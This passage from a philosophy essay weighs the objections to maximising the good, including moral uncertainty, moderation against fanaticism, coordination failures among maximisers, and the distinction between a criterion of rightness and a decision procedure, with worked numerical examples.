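Without diminishing returns, she has no reason to hedge. If each hour spent on speed were always worth 1 unit, and each hour spent on care had an expected value of half a unit, she should spend all 100 hours on speed. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* makes the same point about donors, who should give only to the cause that looks best in expectation. Most donors give too little to use up a cause's best opportunities, and Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that dividing money between moral outlooks made no sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

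Uncertainty can even push a maximiser to an extreme. If a donor thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that hens matter as much as people, and a 99 per cent chance that they don't matter at all, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good in expectation as the nets. She should then give nothing to people, because of a view she is almost certain is false. Ardenlk's claim that moral uncertainty strongly favours moderation therefore holds only when the views differ modestly or returns diminish quickly.

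Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that, where possible, a person should weight how strongly each moral theory favours an option by how likely she thinks the theory is to be true. Tarsney, in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, also argues that rationality can require people to hedge. Ord's example is killing a million people to save a million and one. To a utilitarian this is a gain of one life, but on every other theory the killing is terrible, so a small doubt about utilitarianism is enough to rule it out. The rule leads to restraint here, although it leads to the extreme in the case of the hens.

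*Worldview Diversification*, from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, avoids the extreme by giving up the common scale. The grantmaker's staff doubt there is any neutral way to compare a gain for hens with a gain for people, so they divide money between outlooks according to how credible they find each one overall. This is a sensible way to spend a large budget, but it does not maximise the good, and the staff accept that they will fail to maximise by any single standard.

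### Complacency

Ardenlk also replied that Karnofsky had warned about the wrong danger. Most people want others to like them, grew up with ordinary moral beliefs, and would enjoy a normal life with holidays and children. They are therefore drawn much more strongly to moderation than to fanaticism, and need reminding of what is important about maximising.

The right advice depends on where someone starts. Ord puts typical giving at about 1 per cent of income, which is like the hospital spending 4 hours on speed. Someone who gives that much can give far more before she needs to worry about the equivalent of the last few hours. She can also do much more good without solving any hard question about value. In Chappell's example, training a guide dog costs $50,000, while $50 can restore the sight of someone with trachoma, an eye infection. He accepts that some trade-offs are unclear, but thinks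 this means only that the best option will sometimes be hard to identify.

Moderation is also risky, because the ordinary beliefs that restrain a maximiser may be wrong. Ord says that theories which clash with common opinion are less likely to contain the prejudices of their time, so they can reveal a group whose suffering everyone ignores, but they are also more likely to recommend something terrible. Karnofsky's warning is most useful to people who already give a great deal and spend their time with others who do the same. He had noticed some of them showing off how little moderation they accepted.

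### When many people share the aim

Even if a proper maximiser would avoid factions and lies, Karnofsky pointed out that spreading an aim can harm that aim. Suppose a campaigner persuades 100 people to maximise the good. Eighty of them each do 10 more units of good, but the other 20 begin to lie for their causes and each destroy 50 units by making people less willing to trust charities. The campaign has reduced the total by 200 units, even though nobody has shown that the aim itself is mistaken. (Self-effacing theories raise the same possibility.)

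David Manheim, replying to Karnofsky, compared effective altruism to exercise, which most people do without trying to be as fit as possible. He also argued that what is best for each individual is often not best for a group. When everyone asks how to have the most impact, too many people choose the same few careers, and the movement lacks the designers, writers and historians it needs.

Suppose 100 volunteers can choose between two causes, and that $n$ volunteers produce $8\sqrt{n}$ units of good in the first and $6\sqrt{n}$ in the second. The first volunteer should choose the first cause. If all 100 follow the same reasoning and choose it too, they produce 80 units, but if 64 choose the first cause and 36 the second, they produce 100. Careful maximisers could avoid this mistake, since a volunteer who knew that 90 people had already joined the first cause would do more good in the second.

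Knowing what others are doing doesn't always help. Suppose two doctors each run a village clinic that does 3 units of good. Together they could reopen a hospital that would do 10, but one doctor alone could do no good there. If each knows that the other is staying at her clinic, each does the most good she can by staying too, and together they produce 6 units instead of 10. Manheim's point holds here even if both doctors know exactly what is good.

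Cooperation also gives a maximiser reason to hold back, even if she has no doubts about her own values. Ord imagines two friends who discover that each is about to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a political issue. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they do better to give their combined $2,000 to a third charity that both value somewhat less. Karnofsky's opposed factions could make similar bargains, but only if they trusted each other to keep them.

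### Criterion or decision procedure

This is mainly an objection to a decision procedure. The hospital manager goes wrong by maximising speed, and we can see her mistake because the table has a column for total value. An act consequentialist will say she should have maximised that total. Nothing in the example suggests that an outcome with less total value would have been just as good a choice.

The objection would count against utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness if well-being, like the manager's figures, were a measure that leaves out something valuable. Karnofsky implies that it is when he says that honesty seems to him good in itself as well as useful. But a critic needs a separate argument that honesty matters apart from its effects, and an act consequentialist who accepts that argument can add honesty to the ranking and keep maximising. The criterion also survives if there is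 no fact about how gains for hens compare with gains for people, but it then rules out fewer choices. Neither the nets nor the campaigns would be better, so a donor could permissibly choose either.

The doctors' case is more of a problem for the criterion. Each does the best she can given what the other does, so neither acts wrongly by the standard of act consequentialism, yet together they lose 4 units of good. Rule consequentialists can say that both should follow a rule that would get them to the hospital, but act consequentialists have to say that two right acts together produce a bad result.

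Someone who wants to live by the aim of maximising the good can't answer Karnofsky's worry by saying that it applies only to the decision procedure, because she can pursue the good only as she understands it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, suggested that people try to do "most of the good" they can. A manager who followed this advice and stopped at 84 hours would achieve 92 per cent of the speed she could have had, and would keep 4 units of care that she had no way of measuring.
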